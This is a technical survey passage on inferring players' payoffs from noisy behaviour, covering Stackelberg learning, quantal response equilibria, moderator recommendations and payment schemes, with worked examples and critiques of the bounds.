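PURE-Exp is a variant for followers who almost always choose their best response. If almost all the responses to one of the leader's actions are the same, the algorithm replaces that action with an equal blend of it and a random mixture, then restarts the count. In the game from Letchford and colleagues, the follower gains 1 from playing L instead of R when the leader plays U, and loses 1 when the leader plays D. With λ = 8, a follower facing U plays R only about once in 3,000 rounds. If the leader plays D a quarter of the time, the follower's gain from L falls to 0.5, and R appears in 1.8% of rounds. The leader can also collect responses while playing D three-quarters of the time,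 then use both sets to solve for the follower's gain from L under U and under D. This magnifies the errors somewhat, but the leader still needs only about a twentieth as many observations as when playing U and D alone for the same accuracy.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on random games because they could not get data from real security settings. By default, each player had ten actions and λ was 8. Each result was an average over five games. The tests that varied game size used 10⁷ responses.

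- The error grew almost linearly with the size of the game. Wu and colleagues see this as confirming their bound, but for a fixed number of responses the bound implies growth with the square root of m and of 1/ρ. It gives linear growth only if m and n increase together.
- For λ between 0.5 and 16, the algorithm worked at every level. Estimates improved more slowly when λ was small and varied more at first when λ was large.
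- Learning slowed when the follower had a clearly best response to each leader action, because the other responses became rare.
- In security games, using the known linear form of the payoffs made learning much faster.
- PURE-Exp did better than PURE against more rational followers, but it too got worse as λ increased further.

They also compared PURE with learning from a fixed set of 100 to a million random commitments, with a million responses in total. PURE used only ten commitments and was much more accurate. Part of its advantage over the largest sets may come from the software, since those sets required a different optimization method that performed worse.

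### Where the advantage fades

A moderate amount of noise in the follower's responses helps the leader learn payoffs, but too much does not. To estimate payoffs to within η, the leader can set ε = λη in the bound, which gives m log(mn/δ)/(ρλ²η²) responses. A higher λ (less noise) makes the follower's behaviour more sensitive to payoffs, but it also makes bad actions rarer. If one of the follower's ten actions is worth 0 and the others are worth 1, ρ is roughly e^(−λ)/n, and the bound implies the following.

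| λ | The worst action appears once in | Responses needed, relative to λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 rounds | 3.8 |
| 2 | 68 rounds | 1 |
| 4 | 490 rounds | 1.8 |
| 8 | 27,000 rounds | 25 |
| 16 | 80 million rounds | 18,500 |

Wu and colleagues describe ρ as of order 1/n for typical followers, which is true for any fixed λ but omits the factor e^(−λ). They cite human experiments that estimated λ at 7.6, and others that estimated it at between 4 and 16, for payoffs between 0 and 1. The upper part of that range is already unfavourable in the worst case, but in their random games 1/ρ grew only about linearly with n on average.

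PURE-Exp can't help if an action is this bad in every row, because no commitment makes it more attractive. But the leader often doesn't need to know the follower's payoff from such an action. If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an action that appears once in 27,000 rounds hardly affects the leader's average. The follower's payoff matters more in games like the one with the dominated action, where a rare response could reduce the leader's payoff by 99.

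All of this takes λ as given. A leader who assumes that λ is 8 when it is 4 will estimate every payoff difference at half its true size. The leader will still predict the follower's behaviour correctly, because the predictions depend only on the product of λ and the payoffs, so the mistake does not affect the choice of commitment. But it would mislead a policymaker who wants to know how much a rule harms the people it affects. The problem is worse if λ varies between commitments, for instance because the follower thinks harder when more is at stake. The rows of the table would then have different scales, and predictions for mixed commitments would be wrong.

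The leader also has to be able to choose the commitments. If the leader in the game from Letchford and colleagues had only ever played U and D equally often, the follower would have played L and R equally often too. A follower indifferent between all outcomes would have produced the same record, so more data wouldn't help. A follower who looks ahead may also respond misleadingly on purpose. *Responding to Promises* (2024) cites work on this problem for followers who are otherwise perfectly rational.

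### Choosing better experiments

The leader can often learn faster by choosing each commitment in light of earlier responses. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which both players choose continuous quantities. After each response, the leader re-estimates the follower's parameters by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly the response probabilities depend on the parameters. The estimates converge to the true values, and their errors approach a normal distribution.

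A second version balances learning against the leader's own costs. The leader minimizes the expected cost minus a bonus for information, and the bonus shrinks to zero over time. When both players' costs are quadratic, the leader's action converges to the best one. In simulations with three unknown parameters, a leader who explored got closer to the best action in early rounds than one who didn't, but the difference had disappeared by the end of 100 rounds.

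These results assume that every leader action would eventually distinguish any two sets of parameters. This assumption fails for the payoff tables of Wu and colleagues, where playing one row gives no information about the others. The theory also doesn't determine how many rounds are enough.

The algorithm takes λ as an input, but it might not need to in the quadratic case. The follower's cost in that case includes a known term that links the two players' actions, which fixes the scale of the cost. The follower's average response then determines the unknown parameters without λ, and the spread of the responses around that average determines λ.

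In *Actions Speak What You Want*, Chen, Wang and Yang (2023) extend the approach to games with several steps, where each move changes the situation the players face next. The leader announces a policy, sees the follower's actions but not its rewards, and infers the response rule by maximum likelihood. The paper proves that the leader's average loss compared with the best policy goes to zero, whether the follower plans ahead or is myopic, considering only the current step. Its algorithms are also computationally efficient when the follower is myopic and the game has a suitable linear form.

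Learning is harder when the leader faces a different follower each round. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* that no algorithm can guarantee that the leader's average loss goes to zero when followers with unknown payoffs respond exactly and the leader sees only their actions. Noise doesn't necessarily solve this. If half the followers prefer L to R and the other half prefer R to L by the same amount, the two actions appear equally often, and a leader who applies the logit formula would infer a single follower who is indifferent between them.

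## Learning payoffs when all players respond noisily to each other

In a leader–follower game, the leader can choose what the follower responds to, but at a crossing or in a market, nobody commits first. Each player responds to what the others tend to do, and an observer has to infer the payoffs from whatever behaviour results.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's strategy is a quantal response to the other players' strategies. Every finite game has at least one for any λ. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995.

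Take the two drivers from Roughgarden's table with λ = 1, and let g and h be the probabilities that the row driver and the column driver go. Going instead of stopping gains the row driver 1 − 6h on average, so

g = 1 / (1 + exp(6h − 1)) and h = 1 / (1 + exp(6g − 1)).

These equations have three solutions. In one, each driver goes 30.4% of the time. In the other two, one driver goes 67.4% of the time and the other 4.5%. As λ grows, the three solutions approach the three Nash equilibria of the crossing.

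To find the row driver's payoffs, the observer takes logarithms, as with a single follower:

log(g / (1 − g)) = λ · [(1 − h) · D_S + h · D_G].

One equilibrium gives one equation in two unknowns, but an observer who knows λ and sees the same drivers in two of the equilibria can solve for both, getting D_S = 1 and D_G = −5. The observer can recover the scale of these numbers because multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant changes the quantal response equilibria, as *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) points out. The scale can't be recovered from exact equilibrium play.

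Economists used this kind of inversion well before computer scientists did. Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions*, study players who each receive a private random shock to their payoffs. With the usual distribution for the shocks, the choice probabilities satisfy the equations of a quantal response equilibrium. The economist first estimates how often each player takes each action, then treats those frequencies as known and estimates each player's payoffs separately, without having to compute an equilibrium.

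The difficulty is getting enough variation in what each player faces. When airlines decide whether to enter a market, for example, a large population attracts both an airline and its rivals, so we may not be able to separate the market's appeal from the effect of competition in the data. Bajari and colleagues look for something that directly affects a rival's profits but not the airline's own, such as the rival's productivity. Events that move players from one equilibrium to another without changing their payoffs would also help, as in the crossing example.

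In 2012, Honorio and Ortiz wrote in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* that they knew of no method for estimating unknown payoffs from quantal response equilibria. The work of Bajari and colleagues was effectively such a method, though they did not call it that.

### Why a zero-sum game has only one

Computer scientists have mostly studied two-player zero-sum games, where a single table Q describes both players' payoffs. The row player receives Q(a, b) and the column player loses the same amount. If the row player plays a with probability μ(a) and the column player plays b with probability ν(b), the equilibrium equations are

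μ(a) ∝ exp(λ Σ_b Q(a, b) ν(b)),

ν(b) ∝ exp(−λ Σ_a μ(a) Q(a, b)).

The same pair of strategies solves

max over μ, min over ν of μᵀQν + (1/λ) · H(μ) − (1/λ) · H(ν),

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy. This is the ordinary zero-sum game with a bonus for each player who randomizes, and the bonus is called entropy regularization. If ν is held fixed, the best μ makes Σ_b Q(a, b) ν(b) − (1/λ) log μ(a) the same for every action a, which is the logit formula again.

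In a zero-sum game, the bonus also makes the equilibrium unique. A player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so several strategies can tie for best without the bonus. Once the bonus is added, a strategy halfway between two tied strategies would beat both, because its entropy is higher than the average of theirs. Each player therefore has exactly one best strategy against any given opponent strategy. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are also interchangeable: if (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′) are equilibria, so is (μ, ν′). Both μ and μ′ are then best against ν′, so they are the same, and the same argument applies to ν and ν′. The crossing isn't zero-sum, and its equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable, so it can have three equilibria.

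### Differentiating through the equilibrium

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, used this uniqueness to train a payoff model by gradient descent. They objected to Nash equilibrium because it often gives some actions zero probability, it may not be unique, and it can jump when payoffs change slightly, which leaves gradient descent without a usable slope.

Their program starts with a guess at the parameters and uses them to compute a payoff table, which may depend on circumstances such as the weather in an anti-poaching game. It finds the quantal response equilibrium with Newton's method and scores the result by the probability it gave to the actions people took. The program then computes how the score would change if each payoff changed slightly. It does this by solving a system of linear equations, obtained by differentiating the equilibrium conditions, so it doesn't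 have to retrace the solver's steps. It adjusts the parameters and repeats. The same method works inside a larger neural network.

Ling and colleagues also extended the method to games with several moves. In a simple poker game with 13 cards, each player has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) complete plans, but 52 numbers are enough to describe a strategy move by move. Ling and colleagues proved that adding a suitable entropy bonus at each decision point gives the quantal response equilibrium of the game in which players choose among complete plans, excluding redundant ones.

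They tested the method on simulated players with λ fixed at 1:

- In rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, the stakes depended on two observed features through six unknown weights.
- In one-card poker with a stacked deck of four cards, the program learned the deck from the betting. With real players, it would learn the deck they believed they were playing with.
- In a security game, a defender divided five analysts between two targets. The program learned the value of each target from the defender's choices alone.

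Estimates generally improved with more data, but with 200 observations the rock-paper-scissors weights could drift from their true values. Increasing the observations from 2,000 to 5,000 improved the predicted strategies but not the weights. In a poster on an early version of the work, Ling, Kolter and Fang warned that predicting strategies well does not imply that the payoffs are right.

### From equilibrium to linear equations

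Liao and colleagues avoid solving for equilibria by taking logarithms, with the first action of each player as a reference:

Σ_b [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] · ν(b) = (1/λ) · log(μ(a)/μ(1)) for a = 2, …, m,

Σ_a μ(a) · [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −(1/λ) · log(ν(b)/ν(1)) for b = 2, …, n.

If the observer knows λ and both players' probabilities, these are m + n − 2 linear equations in the unknown payoffs.

A penalty kick is a small example. The kicker always scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, and otherwise scores with an unknown probability that depends on which side the kick goes to. The kicker's payoff is the probability of scoring.

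| | Dive left | Dive right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | θ₁ | 1 |
| **Kick right** | 1 | θ₂ |

Suppose λ is 5, the kicker goes left 31.1% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 46.6% of the time. The two equations are

0.466 θ₁ − 0.534 θ₂ + 0.068 = −0.159,

0.311 θ₁ − 0.689 θ₂ + 0.378 = 0.027,

and their solution is θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 0.6. The goalkeeper is better at saving kicks to the left.

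The example works because two of the four payoffs are known. In a 3×3 game with no payoffs known in advance, one equilibrium gives four equations for nine entries. Adding a constant to the whole table never affects play, which leaves eight quantities to find, twice the number of equations. If both players choose each action a third of the time, for instance, the equations hold exactly when the three rows have equal sums and the three columns do too. The table could therefore be rock-paper-scissors at any stakes, a table of zeros or any 3×3 magic square.

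Watching the same game for longer doesn't add equations, because the equilibrium is unique. An observer could vary the game instead, say by adding known bonuses to some outcomes. Two versions of a 3×3 game give eight equations, but one equation is redundant, so the observer needs three versions.

The alternative is to assume more structure. Liao and colleagues suppose that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, Q(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ. The equations then become

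Xθ = y,

where X stacks the coefficients from both players' equations and y contains the log-ratios divided by λ. They prove that the equilibrium determines θ if and only if X has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. This requires d ≤ m + n − 2.

A system with enough equations can still have too low a rank to determine the payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors with three unknown stakes has four equations, but both players face the same situation and play the same strategy, so the column player's two equations repeat the row player's. The rank is at most two, so a single equilibrium can't determine the three stakes. Ling and colleagues had six weights to learn, so they needed the stakes to change with the features. Each setting of the features gives two independent equations, so they needed at least three settings.

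### Estimates from finite data

With real data, Liao and colleagues replace the probabilities in X and y with observed frequencies and choose the θ that minimizes ‖Xθ − y‖². If the rank condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sum of squared errors over the payoff table is at most of order

(m² + n² + (m + n) · log(1/δ)) / N

after N observations. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the typical error by a factor of ten.

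The constants this bound omits can be large. In the penalty example, the two equations are fairly similar, which magnifies sampling errors. After 1,000 kicks, the estimate of θ₁ would have a standard error of about 0.13, more than half the true value of 0.2. Rare actions add to the error, as they do with a single follower.

If the rank condition fails, many θ fit, and Liao and colleagues report a set of them. The set contains every θ below a chosen size for which ‖Xθ − y‖² is at most κ, a threshold that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With a suitable κ, the set contains every θ that fits the true equilibrium, with high probability, and shrinks toward the set of all such θ at the rate 1/√N. Under the logit formula, a small change in an action's probability changes the equations only slightly, whereas with exact equilibria, an action too rare to appear in the data could completely change which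 payoffs fit. A suitable κ still depends on how rare the rarest action is.

They tested both cases on simulated games with λ = 0.5, using between a thousand and a million observations and 100 repetitions. When the two players had 4 and 6 actions and there were two features, the errors fell at close to the predicted rate. When each player had 6 actions and there were six features, the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium they implied did. Although that game has ten equations for six unknowns, too many of the equations were redundant to determine the payoffs uniquely.

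### Games that change as they are played

Liao and colleagues also consider Markov games, where the players' actions affect the situation, or state, they face next. For example, a retailer's price today affects its stock tomorrow. At each step the players act as if in a matrix game whose payoffs Q combine the immediate reward with the value of what follows.

The observer first recovers Q at each step by stacking the linear equations from all the states. The observer also estimates from the data how actions lead to new states, and then subtracts the expected future value:

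r(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − γ · E[V(next state)].

Here r is the reward, V is the value of a state and γ is the discount factor. Errors in V carry over into the rewards, so the reward at one step is uniquely determined only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. The error again shrinks like 1/√T with T recorded plays of the game if the players visit every state often enough. A second version fits a parametric model of the players' strategies across states. It doesn't require frequent visits to every state, but it guarantees only a small average error, weighted toward the states that players visit most.

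In a simulation with four states, five actions per player and six steps, the results were mixed.

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The theory predicts that errors fall by 68% with ten times as much data. The error in strategies fell by 66%, but the error in rewards fell by only 41%. When the sample doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the error in rewards fell by 8%. Liao and colleagues describe the reward estimates as statistically consistent, but these figures don't show the estimates converging at the predicted rate.

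### When λ is unknown

All of these methods take λ as given but, as with a single follower, play determines only the product of λ and the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that multiplying the payoffs by s divides the fitted λ by s, so recording payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes the same players look a hundred times less rational when judged by λ.

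Knowing one payoff fixes the units for the others. If the observer of the penalty kicks knew that θ₂ was 0.6, the same two equations would determine both θ₁ and λ. *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (Chui, Hartline and Wright, 2022) uses this idea with human players. A player's payoff is v · x + p, where x is an amount of some good, p is a payment in money and v is the unknown value of the good. Because λ multiplies the known payment as well as v · x, behaviour depends on both λ and λv, so the analyst can estimate λ and v.

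The researchers recruited participants online to play 24 different 3×3 games once each. Participants saw only their total payoffs. The researchers split these totals into goods and payments afterwards, using values of v that they hid from the estimation methods. Estimates of v based on quantal response equilibrium had an average error of 10–14%. Estimates based on Nash equilibrium were off by 20% for the highest value and by more than 1,000% for the lowest. Without the payments, estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. Models in which some people follow simple rules of thumb had errors of 5–8%, so logit noise alone doesn't capture how these participants played.

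*Blind Inverse Game Theory* uses the linear equations of Liao and colleagues but fixes the scale by assuming that the weights satisfy ‖θ‖ = 1. Least squares gives an estimate of λθ, whose length estimates λ and whose direction estimates θ. The paper proves that the answer is unique if and only if X has rank d and play is not uniform. (The second condition follows from the first, since uniform play would make y zero, leaving θ = 0 as the only solution.) If no action is too rare, the errors in θ and 1/λ are both at most of order √((m + n) · log(1/δ) / N).

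In the main test, two players had ten actions each, the payoffs had five features, and the true λ was 0.5. The table shows the average error in θ after 10,000 observations.

| Method | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| λ estimated, using ‖θ‖ = 1 | 0.12 |
| λ assumed to be 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| λ assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
| λ assumed to be 0.25 | 1.04 |

The paper describes the new method as performing almost as well as one that is given the true λ, but the new method is given the correct scale of the payoffs, which makes the comparison less impressive. The large errors in the table are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming twice the true λ halves every estimated payoff, which moves a vector of length 1 by 0.5, and assuming half the true λ doubles every payoff, which moves the vector by 1. When the assumed length of θ was wrong by up to a factor of ten, the estimated λ was wrong in proportion,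 but the direction of θ remained accurate. An observer who knows neither λ nor the size of the payoffs can learn the relative importance of the features but not how rational the players are.

Differences in rationality between players are easier to detect. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, consider a stronger and a weaker player in rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. If both had the same λ, they would play the same strategy whatever the stakes, so any difference between their strategies must come from different values of λ and not from the scale of the shared payoff table. They learn a separate λ for each stage of a game by gradient descent. They also replace their earlier solver with one that is orders of magnitude faster on random games.

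### When players respond to particular actions

In a quantal response equilibrium, players respond to the average behaviour of the others, which is why each equilibrium gives so few equations. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, consider players who respond to the particular actions the others have just taken. They prove that if λ is known, the choice probabilities after each combination of the others' actions determine all the differences between a player's payoffs for that combination. In a 3×3 game, this gives six differences per player, two for each action of the opponent. As with a single follower, behaviour doesn't determine the remaining constant for each combination, so An and Du require the player's payoffs for that combination to sum to zero.

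The theorem requires data on every combination of the others' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. In their largest simulations, with 40 to 300 players, An and Du assume that payoffs depend only on a player's own action and on how many players choose each action. This is a known structure in Kuleshov and Schrijvers' sense, although a neural network replaces the short list of parameters. The simulated players also respond to a running average of past payoffs instead of the latest actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The method still recovered payoff differences accurately, even with 300 players, when it had the right model of how they learn. In the smaller games, the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong λ, led to poor predictions of how the players would behave if they learned differently.

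## Learning payoffs by issuing recommendations

An observer who can change what players expect of each other can learn more than one who only watches them reach an equilibrium. Alanqary and colleagues study a moderator with this ability, such as a navigation app that recommends routes to drivers. The moderator tries to learn the players' payoffs by seeing who ignores its recommendations.

### Recommendations and deviations

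In each round, the moderator announces a distribution x over joint actions, draws one joint action from it and privately tells each player its own part. If player i is told to play a, its incentive to play b instead is

φ_i(a, b, x) = Σ x(a, s) · [u_i(b, s) − u_i(a, s)],

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions s. If φ is never positive, x is a correlated equilibrium. The moderator then sees what everyone does.

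Alanqary and colleagues consider two kinds of player. A best-responding player picks an action with the highest expected payoff and breaks ties at random. A noisy player who is told to play a chooses b with probability proportional to exp(λφ_i(a, b, x)) if φ_i(a, b, x) is at least zero, and never chooses b otherwise. Obeying the recommendation gives φ_i = 0, so the noisy player always has some chance of obeying.

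This form of quantal response is unusual because players never choose an action worse than the recommended one, whereas in the standard logit model they sometimes do. Alanqary and colleagues justify this by treating the recommendation as a reference point, so that players only consider alternatives that are at least as good.

The moderator uses only the set of actions a player might choose, not how often the player chooses each one. Alanqary and colleagues ignore the frequencies because the moderator may not know the exact response rule, including λ. If only λ were unknown, though, the frequencies would still determine payoff differences up to scale. A better reason to use the set is that it doesn't depend on the logit formula, so the method works for any players who sometimes make each deviation that doesn't lower their payoff and never make one that does.

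Real players may not be so careful. A standard logit player plays every action sometimes, so the set would always contain every action and the moderator would learn nothing from it. At λ = 0, a standard logit player chooses at random among all actions, which reveals nothing about the payoffs, whereas the player in this model chooses at random only among the actions that don't lose, which makes λ = 0 the easiest case for the moderator.

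### From signs to payoffs

At the crossing, suppose the moderator always tells the row driver to stop and tells the column driver to go with probability h. With the payoffs in Roughgarden's table, the row driver expects to gain

(1 − h) · D_S + h · D_G = 1 − 6h

by going. The driver therefore goes some of the time if h is at most 1/6, and never if h is higher. If the moderator finds this switching point, it follows that D_S is positive and D_G = −5 · D_S.

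Alanqary and colleagues prove that this works in any generic game without weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if another action is never worse and sometimes better. "Generic" excludes coincidences, such as three actions whose payoffs, plotted as points, lie on a straight line. In these games, the sets of possible deviations determine each player's payoffs up to shifts and a positive scale.

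For two actions a and b, let w(a, b) be the list of payoff gains from playing b instead of a, with one entry for each combination of the others' actions. The moderator can find the sign of any weighted average of these entries by choosing the probabilities in x. Putting all the weight on one entry gives its sign. Since neither action weakly dominates the other, at least one entry is positive and at least one is negative. The moderator can then average a positive entry with a negative one and find the weights at which the sign changes, which gives the ratio of the two entries. Repeating this for the other entries determines w(a, b) up to a positive factor.

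These factors could still differ between pairs of actions. But for any three actions,

w(a, c) = w(a, b) + w(b, c),

so the three lists are the sides of a triangle. The moderator knows the direction of each side, which fixes the triangle's shape and leaves only its size unknown. Because this holds for every three actions, all of a player's payoff differences share one unknown scale.

The argument fails for dominated actions. In the game from Wu and colleagues where one of the follower's actions is always worse by 0.1, every weighted average of the payoff differences has the same sign. The moderator would learn that the action is worse but not by how much, whereas the choices of a standard logit follower with a known λ reveal the size of the gap.

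### The binary search

The algorithm first finds the signs. To do this, the moderator takes each combination of the other players' actions, recommends it to them, and recommends each of player i's actions equally often. The algorithm then finds each ratio by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switching point. For the row driver, the search begins as follows.

| h | Expected gain from going | Does the driver ever go? | The switching point is between |
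|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −2 | No | 0 and 0.5 |
| 1/4 | −0.5 | No | 0 and 0.25 |
| 1/8 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 3/16 | −0.125 | No | 0.125 and 0.188 |
| 5/32 | 0.063 | Yes | 0.156 and 0.188 |

Finally, the moderator solves the linear equations from the triangles to put all of a player's differences on the same scale.

Let n be the number of players, m the largest number of actions and M the number of joint actions. A player with m actions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of actions, and each pair has M/m entries to compare. This takes fewer than mM/2 searches per player, and each search needs about log(1/ε) distributions to reach precision ε. The total is

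O(nmM log(1/ε))

distributions, provided that all payoff differences lie between two fixed positive numbers in size.

The factor m seems avoidable. The moderator could compare every action with a single reference action, then use one extra search per action to match the scales. That would take on the order of nM log(1/ε) distributions.

The bound counts distributions, and the moderator has to repeat each one over several rounds to be confident that a player never makes a particular deviation. Alanqary and colleagues show that m · exp(λC) · ln(1/δ) rounds are enough for an error probability of δ, where C is the largest payoff difference. At the crossing, a few rounds are enough. If going is at least as good as stopping for the row driver, the driver goes at least half the time, so the chance of seeing five stops in a row is at most 1 in 32.

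A more serious problem is that players in this model expect everyone else to obey. In the search above, the column driver knows that the moderator always tells the row driver to stop, and so expects to gain 1 by going, even when told to stop. With λ = 1 and h = 1/8, the column driver would go about 74% of the time. The row driver would still assume that the column driver goes with probability 1/8, and so would sometimes go too, usually causing a crash. Real drivers would soon stop believing the announced probabilities, but the players in this model never learn from experience.

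### What best responses hide

A best-responding player reveals only the best action, which may not be enough to determine the payoffs. Alanqary and colleagues prove this with two games in which the first player has four actions and the second has two. The table shows the first player's payoffs.

| | Game 1, against b₁ | Game 1, against b₂ | Game 2, against b₁ | Game 2, against b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
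| **a₁** | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **a₂** | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | 7 |
| **a₃** | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| **a₄** | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In both games, a₁ is best if the probability of b₁ is below 1/3, a₂ is best between 1/3 and 1/2, a₃ between 1/2 and 0.6, and a₄ above 0.6. So if the player always chooses a best response, no recommendation could distinguish the games. But shifts and rescaling can't turn one into the other, because the change in payoffs from a₂ to a₃ is twice as large in the second game, while the change from a₁ to a₂ is a third smaller.

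A noisy player's choices distinguish the two games. Suppose the moderator recommends a₁ and the player expects b₁ with probability 0.43. The best action is a₂ in both games, but a₃ gains 0.155 over a₁ in the first game and loses 0.27 in the second. The player therefore sometimes chooses a₃ in the first game but never in the second. In the first game, the player chooses a₃ 31% of the time when λ is 1 but only 0.4% of the time when λ is 20, because a larger λ makes the player choose the better action a₂ more often. As λ grows further, the player's choices in the two games approach each other.

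Plotting the actions as points shows why best responses don't reveal enough. Each action's horizontal coordinate is its payoff against b₁, and its vertical coordinate is its payoff against b₂. The four points form a boundary with three edges, running from the top left to the bottom right. The player's beliefs about b₁ and b₂ give a direction, and the best response is the point farthest in that direction. The best response changes when the direction is at right angles to an edge, so best responses reveal the slopes of the edges but not their lengths. Both games have edges with slopes −1/2, −1 and −3/2, but the lengths differ.

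When the other players have more combinations of actions, the plot has more dimensions and the boundary is made of flat faces. For games without weakly dominated actions, Alanqary and colleagues characterize all the games that we can't tell apart from best responses. Roughly, we can slide the faces of a player's boundary in or out without changing the best responses, as long as we don't tilt any face or change which faces meet at each corner.

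The theorem shows only that some games can't be learned from best responses. A player with two actions has only one list of payoff differences, so the switching points determine it up to scale. Best responses are also enough in rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. All three actions are equally good at one set of beliefs, so the moderator can find the direction of every side of the triangle.

### Advice that players follow

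The operator of a navigation app may care less about learning drivers' payoffs than about recommending routes they will take. Alanqary and colleagues give an algorithm for this purpose. They define the moderator's regret in a round as the sum of φ over the deviations the players make, so the regret is zero if everyone follows the recommendations.

The moderator tracks all payoff differences consistent with past behaviour and chooses a point near the middle of this set as a guess. It computes a correlated equilibrium for the guessed payoffs and recommends it until somebody deviates. The deviations can't produce a total gain under the guessed payoffs or a total loss under the true ones. This gives a linear inequality that the true payoffs satisfy, and the moderator discards the part of the set that violates it. The guess lies either on the boundary of the cut or in the discarded part.

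The regret in a round is at most the distance between the guess and the true payoffs, measured in the direction of the cut. A large regret is therefore possible only while the set is wide in that direction. Reducing the set's volume isn't enough to prevent this, because a set with a tiny volume can still be long and thin. The algorithm therefore expands the set by a margin of 1/T before finding its centre, where T is the number of rounds. With this change, cuts in wide directions always remove a fixed share of the expanded set's volume, so they can happen only a limited number of times. The total regret is

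O(nM log T),

which means that the average regret per round goes to zero.

This bound also holds for best-responding players, even though the moderator may never learn their payoffs. A correlated equilibrium only requires every recommendation to be a best response, so two games that best responses can't distinguish have the same correlated equilibria. The moderator can therefore recommend actions from a correlated equilibrium without knowing which of these games is the true one.

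But low regret doesn't guarantee that nobody wants to deviate. A noisy player may obey even when it would gain by deviating, and the moderator's regret is then zero. The definition also gives little weight to recommendations the moderator rarely makes, because φ is the player's expected gain multiplied by the probability of the recommendation.

### Paying the players

Zhang and colleagues let the moderator, whom they call the principal, pay players as well as send them signals. They assume that each player has low regret in the usual sense, meaning that for each signal, the player's total payoff is at most C√T below what the best fixed action would have earned. C is a constant unrelated to the largest payoff difference above. Players can use any learning method that meets this bound, and the moderator doesn't need to know which one.

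With a single player, the moderator offers a payment for each action. After every round, it lowers the payment for the action the player chose and raises the others to keep the total constant. The player moves toward actions with a high payoff plus payment, and the moderator tries to minimize that sum, so this is a zero-sum game. When both sides play with low regret, the average payments come close to an equilibrium, where they exactly cancel the differences in payoff between actions.

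Suppose a driver at an empty crossing values stopping at $0 and going at $1. The average payments would approach $1.50 for stopping and $0.50 for going, so the moderator would learn that going is worth $1 more to the driver than stopping. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this method needs on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds to reach precision ε.

With several players, the moderator learns one player's payoffs against one combination of the others' actions at a time. It signals an action to each of the other players and pays them 2 for playing it. Disobeying can gain them at most 1, so they nearly always obey. The player whose payoffs the moderator is learning therefore faces the intended actions and doesn't have to trust an announcement of what the others will play.

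The signals are also useful because low-regret players may respond to old incentives. A player who has done much better than any fixed action would have could ignore new payments for a long time and still satisfy the regret condition. With signals, the condition applies separately to each one, so a player can't use success under one signal to offset losses under another.

The methods compare as follows.

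| | Recommendations to noisy players | Payments to low-regret players |
|---|---|---|
| Players respond to | The announced distribution | Past rewards |
| Possible mistakes | Choosing a less profitable deviation, but never a losing one | Any, if regret stays low |
| Weakly dominated actions | Excluded | Allowed |
| What the moderator learns | Payoffs up to shifts and each player's scale | Payoffs up to shifts |
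| Enough for precision ε | O(nmM log(1/ε)) distributions, each repeated | O((nm³M³ + n⁴m⁴M²C²)/ε²) rounds |

Payments reveal the scale of each player's payoffs, as they did for the search advertisers, so a toll planner could compare how much two drivers would pay to avoid a delay.

The log(1/ε) and 1/ε² rates differ because they assume different player behaviour. Players with low regret can act for a long time as if their payoffs were slightly different, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with such players no method can reach precision ε in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds. The first version of their paper also considered players who choose only actions that survive repeated removal of dominated actions. For those players, a binary search for the smallest payment that makes a player choose an action takes O(nM log(1/ε)) rounds.

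Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the total payment needed to learn an n-player game is at least on the order of the number of rounds needed to learn a game with n − 1 players. In their example, the extra player strongly prefers an action that makes everyone else's choices irrelevant, so the moderator has to pay this player to choose a different action in every round that reveals anything about the others.

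Once the moderator knows the payoffs approximately, it can steer players toward an outcome it prefers. Zhang and colleagues show that the moderator's average result, after subtracting payments, comes within poly(M, C)/T^(1/4) of the best it could achieve in a correlated equilibrium with payments.

### How the bounds grow with the number of players

These bounds are polynomial in M, but M grows exponentially with the number of players. For thirty drivers who can stop or go, M is about a billion, nmM is about 64 billion and M³ is about 10²⁷. A better algorithm wouldn't help much because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, each round reveals only one joint action, which carries at most log₂ M bits. The moderator has to learn a payoff difference for each driver and each combination of the other drivers' actions. With thirty drivers, this takes at least half a billion rounds for each binary digit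 of precision. The same counting argument applies to recommendations.

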